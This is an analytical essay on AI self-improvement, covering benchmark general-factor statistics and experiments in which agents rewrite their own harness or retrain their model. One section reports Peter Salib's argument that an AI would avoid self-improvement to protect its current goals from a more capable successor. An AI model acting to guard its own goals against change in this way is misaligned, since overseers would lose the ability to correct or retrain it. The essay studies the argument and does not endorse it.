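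Another solution keeps the endless chain but weakens the trust between its members. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) constructs theories that each prove only that the next is free of contradictions. That is enough for a goal like "do not destroy the world", because any failure would happen at a definite time and a finite calculation could confirm it. It isn't enough for "press the button eventually", because failure could not be confirmed on any particular day. By the same reasoning, this kind of trust could cover "never damage the laboratory" but not "design a catalyst someday". Adding a deadline, as in "design a catalyst by the end of next year", would make the catalyst goal checkable too.

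Because of Löb's theorem, an agent would normally have to check every proof by an assistant that shares its axioms. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) avoids this by letting the agent act on statements that are "assertible", meaning that they have a perfect rational justification. Weaver's system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it can't generally infer that an assertible statement is true. He also proves that, if the underlying axioms are true, the system never certifies a false statement of arithmetic as assertible. This seems to prevent endless procrastination, because if no version of the agent ever pressed the button, the versions couldn't all have certified that one of them would.

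A real system would probably avoid the paradox more easily. If each version had a 1% chance of breaking down before it could act, pressing the button now would be worth more than leaving it to the next version. The paradox also requires complete trust in an endless line of successors, and a system that judges its successors by tests could neither prove nor be certain that they would press the button.

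Dividing a task among several agents can also lead to delay, even without an infinite series. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study agents that must together perform an action a certain number of times before a deadline. Each agent wants to do as little of the work as possible, and Schiavone and colleagues find that the agents tend to put it off.

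### Hall's accountant

J. Storrs Hall argues in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* that a self-improving system would do better to buy improvements than to make them all itself. He had already concluded in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that the best evidence for open-ended self-improvement comes from the scientific community, which isn't limited by any one person's memory or lifespan. A single AI of human ability would be in much the same position as a single scientist.

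Hall estimates that about 30,000 people work on improving AI, and assumes that their combined work improves AI as fast as computer hardware improves. One human-level AI working alone would then improve itself by about 0.002% a year, or 0.02% in a decade. Hardware would become about 400 times better over the same decade, at the growth rate his figures imply. Hall concludes that the AI would gain far more by working as an accountant and spending its salary on better hardware each year.

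Hall doubts that an AI could improve itself until it outpaced the market and then stop trading, because he thinks the market would improve too. If the AI got better at making chips, so would Intel, and buying from Intel would still be cheaper. He says his conclusion holds even if the AI spends all its resources on self-improvement and the research community is only 1% as large as he estimated.

An AI that is better than people at everything can still gain from trading with them. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make the hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 instead of the 20 needed to make the video. A self-improving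 system could be better than any accountant and still gain by buying some services from people. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* predicts that this trade would be temporary, because AI systems would eventually learn to make everything they had been buying and would trade only with each other.

Hall's conclusion depends heavily on his starting point, a single AI with the ability of one researcher. He also considers 30,000 copies that take over the work of all the researchers. On his assumptions, they would grow to the equivalent of about 5 billion people within ten years. He regards this as an upper limit, but such growth hardly supports the view that an AI would do better to turn to other work, such as accountancy. He also argued in 2009 that if AI were going to be especially good at programming, there would already be tools that drastically improved programmers' performance. Coding agents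 are now such tools.

A system can also buy improvements only if someone will sell them. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* agrees that a single winner is unlikely if developers share or license their algorithms. But if the leading projects keep their algorithms secret, one of them could gain a large advantage by putting most of its effort into private improvements. In *Fund UberTool?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better ones. He says such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

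Even if Hall is right, trade wouldn't make a system broadly capable. His AI would be an excellent accountant that paid others for everything else. It would do work other than improving itself, but it might never learn any chemistry.

### Why a system might refuse to improve itself

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks that many systems would avoid self-improvement. He reasons that a more capable successor could endanger an AI, just as a more capable AI could endanger people, because the successor may pursue different goals and be better at achieving them. He knows of only one earlier academic paper that formally examines an AI's incentives to improve itself, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. That paper assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialists and that it can't solve the problem of giving them the right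 goals. Salib considers both assumptions debatable, and his own argument requires neither.

Salib's example is an AI trained to produce paper clips. It gets rewards for bending metal and comes to value bending for its own sake. If it trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but it takes metal that the first AI wanted to bend. The first AI would be no safer retraining itself, because it might not value bending afterwards. Even exact copies could become rivals if each valued only the metal it bent itself.

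Whether an AI would act on this fear depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger, and giving an improved version the right goals. Salib considers all six orders in which these could appear. He thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest, since most people can understand it, and giving the improved version the right goals is the hardest. If so, an AI would understand the danger of improving itself before it knew how to do so safely. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems have some control over it.

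Salib allows that some systems might still improve themselves. Faster hardware would be a fairly low-risk improvement, though a much faster version might still develop new priorities. A system that had already solved the problem of controlling its successor's goals would not face this risk. Competition could also push systems to improve themselves against their own interests, just as it may be pushing people to act against theirs. But Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do, for example by showing each other their code.

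This fear need not make a system refuse all self-improvement. Suppose that in the 100-day model, each day of self-improvement has a 5% chance of producing a version that never does the work the system wanted. Each such day then multiplies expected daily output by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the system should work for the last 23 days instead of the last 10 or 11. If the chance is more than about 9%, it shouldn't improve itself at all. Salib's argument therefore depends on how large the risk from each improvement is.

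Changes to the harness are probably less risky than retraining because they don't alter the weights, and Salib says the problem is clearest when a system trains a new model or retrains itself. His argument doesn't cover systems that have no model of their own goals, which people could still use to improve AI for as long as they wanted. Where his argument does apply, it suggests that a system would not be confined to self-improvement, since one that avoided redesigning itself would have more time for other work, such as chemistry.

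### How companies make the choice

AI companies face a similar choice with their chips, because a chip running an experiment for the next model can't also run the current model for customers. Hall assumed that an AI covering its own costs could reinvest no more than its profit margin, which he put at 10%. He noted that an AI in a laboratory, on equipment it didn't have to pay for, could spend all its time on self-improvement. A company with investors is between these two cases, because it can spend more on research than its customers pay for, but only while the investors expect the work to earn enough later.

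An agent that does AI research inside such a company doesn't normally decide how to divide the chips. People give it a task and an amount of computing power. If it never does any chemistry, that is most likely because nobody has asked it to.

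## Do the capabilities of today's AI models rise together?

Nobody can test Chalmers's tracking premise on AI systems that are extremely good at improving themselves, because none exist yet. But researchers have run hundreds of AI models on the same tests, so they can check, for example, whether the models that are better at coding are also better at science.

Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explains this. Researchers now look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) writes that this factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

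### Finding the common component

Suppose that eight models take four tests, with these results:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Chemistry | Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 7 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
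| 8 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 25 |

The correlation between any two of these tests is 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that plotting one test's scores against the other's gives a rising straight line, 0 would mean that the scores have no linear relationship, and −1 would mean that the plot gives a falling straight line.

Principal component analysis first rescales the tests so that their scores are equally spread out, which these already are. It then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most across models when the squares of the weights must add up to a fixed total. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most across models while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as tests.

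Here the first component gives all four tests the same weight, so it ranks the models in the same order as their averages. When K tests all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the variance (the total variation in scores) is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If each pair of four tests has a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 3.4 / 4, or 85%, of the variance in the standardized scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would explain 25%.

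A share of 85% means that a model's average score captures most of how it differs from the other models. The models could still share a weakness. If all eight scored zero on a test of contract negotiation, the scores would have no variance, and the weakness wouldn't show up in the analysis.

### How strong is the general factor?

The first component is about as strong in real data. For *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 for 96 model configurations on twelve tests, including tests of academic knowledge, scientific coding and paid professional work. A configuration is a model at one setting for how much it reasons, so the same model can appear more than once. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance.

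Part of this is progress over time, since newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. Zhu removed the release-date trend from each test's scores and measured the effect with factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. The leading factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

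Epoch AI, a research group that collects test results, found a median correlation of 0.73 between how different tests rank AI models. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only somewhat lower, at 0.68, for tests in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the wide range of the models' release dates inflates these figures.

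If one dimension explains so much, a single number for each model should predict its scores quite well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If a test has a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score 50% and GPT-5 about 89%.

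Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. For tests with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A single score misses some of the variation between models. Zhu hid each of the four tests of professional work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The extra factors improved predictions only with the best-performing methods he tried. Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu reports that a 2023 analysis by Burnell, Han and colleagues found three in 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues, who used a more lenient rule for counting factors, found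 eight in 60 models.

These datasets leave out narrow systems, which is a more serious problem for judging the confinement claim. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three tests or fewer, and Zhu required at least eight. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, would not appear in either dataset. Epoch AI says a highly specialized model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own domain. The general factor therefore describes models whose makers mostly wanted them to be good at many things.

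### The Claude component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham examined what remained after the first component, which explained about half of the variance in his data. The second component was only about as large as random data might produce, but it had a recognizable pattern. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

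Ho and colleagues describe this as a profile with strong coding and weaker vision and mathematics. Their own data show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding test than its general capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different strengths.

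Burnham describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve each of them because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

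In a deep world, a self-improving system that raised its underlying ability in order to redesign itself better would also get better at chemistry, while in a contingent world it would have to work on chemistry separately. But separate abilities don't necessarily trade off. Anthropic's models, for example, may have been weaker at mathematics only because Anthropic put less work into it.

### Krakauer's case for hidden trade-offs

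Krakauer argues that the general component has weakened and that it hides trade-offs. His data cover 14 tests and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of these tests: general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), coding (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

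| Models included | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same, with the time trend removed | 19 | 77% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to companies designing their models in increasingly different ways. That may be right, but seven models is a very small sample. With so few models, the first component of five unrelated tests would have a share of 58% or more about one time in twenty. Both 92% and 77% are clearly above chance, but the difference between them is much less certain.

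The component can also weaken when models become more similar in general ability. If the general gap between strong and weak models in the table of eight were half as large and everything else stayed the same, the correlation between tests would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the first component's share from 85% to 62.5%, without any model becoming more specialized. Something like this could have happened in 2024, because the average score in Krakauer's data rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for differences at the top.

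To look for trade-offs, Krakauer subtracts the first component from the scores and calculates the correlations between the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. The correlation between knowledge and coding is −0.40. He concludes that, with the general component removed, "increasing capability on one dimension comes at the expense of another". If gains in coding came at the expense of knowledge, a system that kept improving its own code might well forget some of what it knew about, for example, chemistry.

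### Negative correlations from subtraction alone

The subtraction itself produces negative correlations, even where there is no trade-off. Each of the eight models' scores is calculated as 50, plus or minus 20 for the model's general ability, plus or minus 10 for a talent that matters only for that test. The four talents are unrelated to each other and to general ability, so having one doesn't lower a model's scores on the other tests.

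Because the tests have equal weights, removing the first component means subtracting each model's average. Model 2 has an average of 65, so its scores of 80, 60, 60 and 60 become +15, −5, −5 and −5. Every model's remainders add up to zero, so a model above its own average on one test must be below it on at least one other. After the subtraction, the correlation between any two tests is exactly −1/3.

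The same happens with any number of tests. Suppose the remainders on K tests all have a variance of 1, and their average correlation is r. Their sum is always zero, so the variance of the sum is zero too:

K + K × (K − 1) × r = 0, which gives r = −1 / (K − 1).

That is −1/3 for four tests and −1/4 for five. Krakauer's five tests have nearly equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46, so subtraction alone should produce an average close to −0.25. He found −0.24, so the artefact can account for the whole average.

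It can also explain most of the −0.40 correlation between knowledge and coding. With only 19 models, two tests whose true correlation was −0.25 could easily show one anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.2.

The largest negative value, −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, is too far from −0.25 to dismiss in the same way. It probably reflects a real grouping of the tests, since competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate positively after the subtraction (0.59), as do school arithmetic and coding (0.53). But groups of similar tests produce strong negative values even without a trade-off. If coding and mathematics both depended on one talent, and chemistry and vision on an unrelated one, then after the subtraction a model that was above its average on the first pair would be below it by the same amount on the second. The correlation between the pairs would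 be −1.

Krakauer also points out that four of the six pairs in a four-test analysis were negatively correlated in both periods, and he takes this as a sign that the trade-offs are real. But with four tests, subtraction pushes the average correlation to about −1/3 in every period, so we should expect repeated negative values.

In another analysis, which is a better check, he removes only the trend over time. All ten correlations are then positive, with an average of 0.71. Knowledge correlates at 0.76 to 0.79 with each of the other tests, including coding, so the models that knew more than others of their time were usually better at coding too. His data give no good reason to think that knowledge and coding trade off.

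### Two visual tests

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, found a negative correlation that this artefact doesn't explain. They compared 51 models on twelve tests of spatial and physical understanding, such as pointing to an object or judging distances. The first component accounted for 55.2% of the variance in scores. They measured general ability separately, using nine other tests of skills such as reading documents and answering science questions, and it correlated at 0.95 with that component.

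They then removed the effect of this separate measure of general ability from the scores on the twelve tests. None of the twelve had contributed to it, so the remainders didn't have to add up to zero. The average strength of the correlations fell from 0.487 to 0.250.

One pair became clearly negative. VSI-Bench asks about spaces shown in walkthrough videos, and BLINK tests visual perception across several images. The correlation between their raw scores was 0.002, but it was −0.363 after the removal. To see how this can happen, suppose that each test has a correlation of 0.52 with general ability. That alone should give the two tests a correlation of 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27 with each other. If the actual correlation is about zero, something else must be pulling the scores apart. The standard formula for removing a third variable gives

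(0 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = −0.37.

Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that the two skills trade off among models of equal general ability. But this is one pair out of 66, and chance alone would produce a correlation this far from zero about one time in fifty with the 41 models tested on both skills, so one such pair is unsurprising. The correlation was −0.425 among the 32 models with the best data on general ability, but this isn't an independent check because those models were in the original sample. Even if the pattern is real, it could just be that some developers train more on video and others more on still images.

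### Following instructions and reasoning

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing the effects of a particular change. The researchers analyzed more than 4,000 open models, using a statistical model with one general factor and a separate factor for each of six tests. The general factor rose steadily with model size.

Models trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning) were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following test and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to a test of "soft reasoning". Hardy and colleagues suggest that this may be a trade-off. The gain hardly changed when they repeated the analysis with different samples of questions, but the loss was much less stable.

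These factors measure a model's performance relative to what its general ability predicts, so a model can have a lower value without scoring lower. The tuned and untuned models also came from many different contributors. If tuning did damage reasoning, the cause might be the tuning method, since supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

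### Profiles by ability

Scoring abilities separately shows differences between them that an overall score doesn't. *A Definition of AGI* gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
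| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven abilities improved, three stayed the same and none got worse. But the gains were very uneven. Reasoning rose by 7 points, while the ability to store new long-term memories remained at zero. In August 2026 the newest score on the website for *A Definition of AGI* was still GPT-5's, so these figures are well out of date for current models.

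*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* examined six systems from Google and OpenAI. AI models rated how much each of about 19,500 test questions demanded of eight groups of abilities. The researchers then estimated, for each ability, how demanding a question each system could handle. Averaged over the six systems, the estimates ranged from 5.6 for factual knowledge to 0.3 for object permanence, which normally means understanding that things out of sight still exist.

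The researchers defined the levels separately for each ability, so comparing systems on the same ability is safer than comparing one ability with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 in planning, and the next-best system 2.37. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language, so better planning evidently didn't require much weaker knowledge or language.

### Comparing models and changing one

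Positive correlations between models don't rule out trade-offs within each model. Suppose that four companies divide their budgets between coding and chemistry, and that ability is proportional to the units spent:

| Company | Budget | Coding | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| C | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| D | 80 | 38 | 42 |

Each company faces a strict trade-off between the two abilities, yet the correlation between them across companies is 0.98, because companies with larger budgets do better at both. If all four companies each had a budget of 40 and divided it differently, the correlation would be −1.

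Zhu's data allow a partial check of whether differences in budget explain the general factor. For the 58 models whose training compute is known, he adjusted the scores for both compute and release date. The leading factor's share fell by 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 points when he adjusted for date alone. Differences in compute therefore don't seem to account for the general factor. But the check doesn't cover spending on data and staff, which also varies between companies.

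Negative correlations aren't conclusive either. Two companies could train similar models, one on coding and the other on chemistry, with plenty of room left in each to learn the other subject. Their scores would look like evidence of a trade-off, even though a little more training would give each model both abilities.

A self-improving system would change its own capability profile, perhaps keeping only the changes that raised its coding scores. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 can't show how those changes would affect its chemistry scores, because OpenAI presumably worked on many abilities between the two models. A better test would be to improve one system only at coding and measure its chemistry scores before and after.

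## When an agent rewrites its own code, does it get better at other tasks?

Several research groups have come close to testing this. They let an agent rewrite its own code to do better at some tasks, then tried it on others. Most kept the underlying language model's weights fixed, so the agents could change only their harness.

### Getting better at coding by coding

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a practical relative of Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

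1. A fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring high scorers with few offspring.
2. A language model reads the record of the parent's failures and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real Python software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included a tool for replacing specific text instead of a whole file, and a routine that tried a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

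These features also helped on coding tests not used in the run. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a smaller gain. A version that practiced only on Python tasks ended up slightly better at Python than a version that practiced on all the languages, but worse at the others. It still did much better than the first agent in those other languages, so specializing reduced the gain there but didn't eliminate it.

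None of this shows how performance on chemistry tasks would change. Zhang and colleagues also assume that a higher coding score indicates a greater ability to self-improve, because an agent modifies itself by writing code.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined the public logs and found that, in the SWE-bench run, edits by high-scoring agents were no better than edits by low-scoring ones. A typical edit in that run repaired about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. Across all the runs, 12 of 145 edits repaired the failure that the model had read about, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of failure made no difference.

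He then simulated the SWE-bench run with edits that had an average effect of zero. Some edits helped by luck, and later agents in the archive built on those. The best simulated agent had a median score of 51%, almost the same as the real one. The simulation shows that a score can rise from 20% to 50% without any agent getting better at improving itself. It doesn't prove that the real edits were useless on average, because it takes its settings from the real run.

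The agents got better at one part of self-improvement, changing their code without breaking it. When agents edited themselves, 43% of attempts in the first half of the run produced a working agent, and 55% in the second half. When the first agent did all the editing, its success rate fell from 42% to 23%, probably because its descendants' code had become harder for it to work with.

### High scores and good descendants

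An agent's own score also predicts its descendants' scores poorly. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) took each agent in a finished run and found the best average score among its descendants. This measure is close to Chalmers's H′, with coding ability as H, except that it covers only the systems an agent actually led to. They then checked how well different methods of choosing parents would have predicted that best score.

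| Method of choosing parents | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| SICA, a similar coding agent | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

These correlations are weighted so that predictions based on more test results count more. A correlation of 0.285 means an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because a score from a few dozen tasks is a rough measure of ability, which weakens the correlation.

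The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the pooled results so far of that agent and its descendants. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, their system reached 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also used less than half as much processor time, which is more convincing than the lead of only two tasks.

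In this setting, then, even in coding, an agent's skill at a task is partly separate from its ability to lead to descendants that are good at it. The descendants also faced only coding tests, so a family that scores well could still be poor at other tasks, such as chemistry.

### Outside coding

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first author with the Darwin Gödel Machine, extends self-improvement beyond coding. In the earlier system, the step in which a model proposes features is fixed, and its instructions are about coding. *Hyperagents* replaces that step with a *meta agent*, which rewrites code. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a meta agent and a *task agent*, which does the task itself. The meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

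They tested the new system on two unfamiliar tasks, predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behavior while it learns. During practice, the agents wrote reward functions to make a simulated four-legged robot walk forward. In the test, the reward functions had to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds each, with 95% intervals in brackets.

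| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

The second row is weaker evidence for the confinement claim than it looks. The system improves itself well at coding and scores zero on both of the other tasks, but the starting agent's zero on paper review was a formatting failure. It didn't give its answers in the form the test required, so they all counted as wrong.

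Most of the rise to 0.710 could have come from learning to answer in the right format. According to one agent's stored notes, it agreed with the conference on 38% of accepted papers, 88% of rejected papers and 63% of all papers, so about half of the papers must have been accepted. If the test papers had a similar split, an agent that used the right format and rejected every paper would have scored about 0.5. The rest of the rise, from about 0.5 to 0.71, could have come from learning to judge papers.

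The robot results are more informative. Many of the starting agent's reward functions wouldn't run. The hyperagents built up notes on what the simulator allowed, and nearly always ended up with reward functions that made the robot jump. The adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often ended up with ones that only made it stand tall. Even so, the hyperagents' scores were not statistically significantly different from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine's on either task.

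In one run, a single agent got better at both judging papers and training robots. In a separate run on Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The more general design was therefore not noticeably worse at improving its coding.

### Measuring the ability to improve

Zhang and colleagues also introduced a measure of self-improvement ability that is separate from skill at any task. They take a meta agent and freeze it, so that it can no longer change itself. It then gets 50 rounds to produce better versions of some task agent, A. Its score is

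imp@50 = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of A),

where a separate set of validation tasks determines which new agent is best. Strictly speaking, this measures how well a meta agent improves task agents, and not how well it improves meta agents.

Zhang and colleagues used grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems as the new task. The original meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0, while hyperagents from the earlier runs on papers and robots, which included no mathematics, had a median of 0.630. To find out which part was responsible, they transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately. The meta agent alone gave 0.620, and the task agent alone gave 0.100. In the earlier runs, the meta agents had added a record of each version's scores and a memory of what had worked, which are useful for any task.

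This result supports Chalmers's main reply to the correlation obstacle, which is that a system good at self-improvement may be able to build abilities it lacks. The transferred hyperagents themselves scored 0.0 at grading mathematics, but they produced agents that scored 0.630. In his terms, they had a low H and a high H′.

The first task agent again scored zero at grading because of formatting, though, which exaggerates the effect. In a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred meta agent with a working, human-designed grader. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%.

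The head start also faded when the meta agents could keep changing themselves. After 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 0.640 and the fresh ones 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The underlying language model could presumably already grade mathematics to some extent, so the meta agents only had to find a way to use that ability. They might have done much worse with a model that knew no mathematics.

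*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) extended hyperagents with a component that predicts which tasks an edit will help before anyone tests it. The extended version did better than the original in coding, paper review, robotics and mathematics grading, so the original had room to improve in all four.

### One agent, four goals

Hyperagents received scores on the tasks they were practicing, but the agent in *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had only a general description of its goal. It ran on a 27-billion-parameter model and could change its harness, train its model, or both. Each accepted version became the agent for the next round, with up to ten rounds of three hours each. The agent's instructions were not to make its existing abilities worse, but it couldn't see the tests that would measure them.

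Those tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), Terminal-Bench (practical work on a computer) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The table gives percentages.

| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench | SimpleQA | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 | |
| General | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 | Harness |
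| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 | Harness and model |
| Computer tasks | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 | Harness |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 | Harness and model |

The agent got better at science questions and worse at factual ones with the general goal, and the reverse with the knowledge goal. Random variation probably doesn't explain these four changes. The agents answered 198 science questions and 500 factual questions three times each, and repeating the tests would typically shift the differences by less than 3 points for science and about 1.5 for facts. AIME has only 30 problems, so its rise from 53.3% to 56.7% is little evidence of improvement. Each goal also had only one run, and a second run might have changed the agent quite differently.

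Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the same starting agent toward the same goals. Across all 12 finished agents, the correlation between the GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA scores is −0.87, and none of the 12 was clearly better than the starting agent at both. This is the strongest sign of a trade-off in any of these experiments. Krakauer's negative correlations could come from subtracting a general component, but nothing was subtracted from the scores here.

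The cause is unclear. The agent with the knowledge goal also improved at competition mathematics, so a simple conflict between reasoning and knowledge doesn't explain it. Changes to the model's weights can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.6 Sol changed only the harness when it worked toward the knowledge goal, and the agent still gained 4.6 points on SimpleQA and lost 8.6 on GPQA Diamond.

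A harness affects an agent's behavior, such as how readily it stops reasoning and looks something up. Factual questions and science problems may call for different behavior. If so, a harness that identified the type of question could adjust the agent's behavior to suit it, much as the routine in the two-program argument passes each request to the right program.

Some losses came with no gain. In another run, the agent's goal was to improve on SimpleQA itself, and it could ask for its score along the way, but its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 65.6%.

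### Twenty new science tasks

*RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested four self-improving systems, including hyperagents, on science tasks. All four used the same language model with fixed weights. Each system practiced separately on six collections of tasks, such as chemistry tasks only or data analysis in all fields, which produced 24 improved versions. Every version then attempted the same 20 new tasks in physics, chemistry, earth and space science, and life science, usually three times each. A score of 0.5 means the result matched a reference solution, and 1 is perfect.

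Half of the 24 versions did worse overall than their starting agents. The changes ranged from a loss of 3.3% to a gain of 2.6%, and every version got worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks.

Most of the damage that self-improvement appears to do on other tasks could be variation between runs. If practice had changed nothing, a version would still score lower than its starting agent on about 10 of the 20 tasks by chance. The versions got worse in 253 of 478 comparisons, or 53%. Xu and colleagues give a standard error for each average score, a measure of how much the score would typically vary if they reran the tests. None of the 24 overall changes is as large as two standard errors, so practice had no clear overall effect in either direction.

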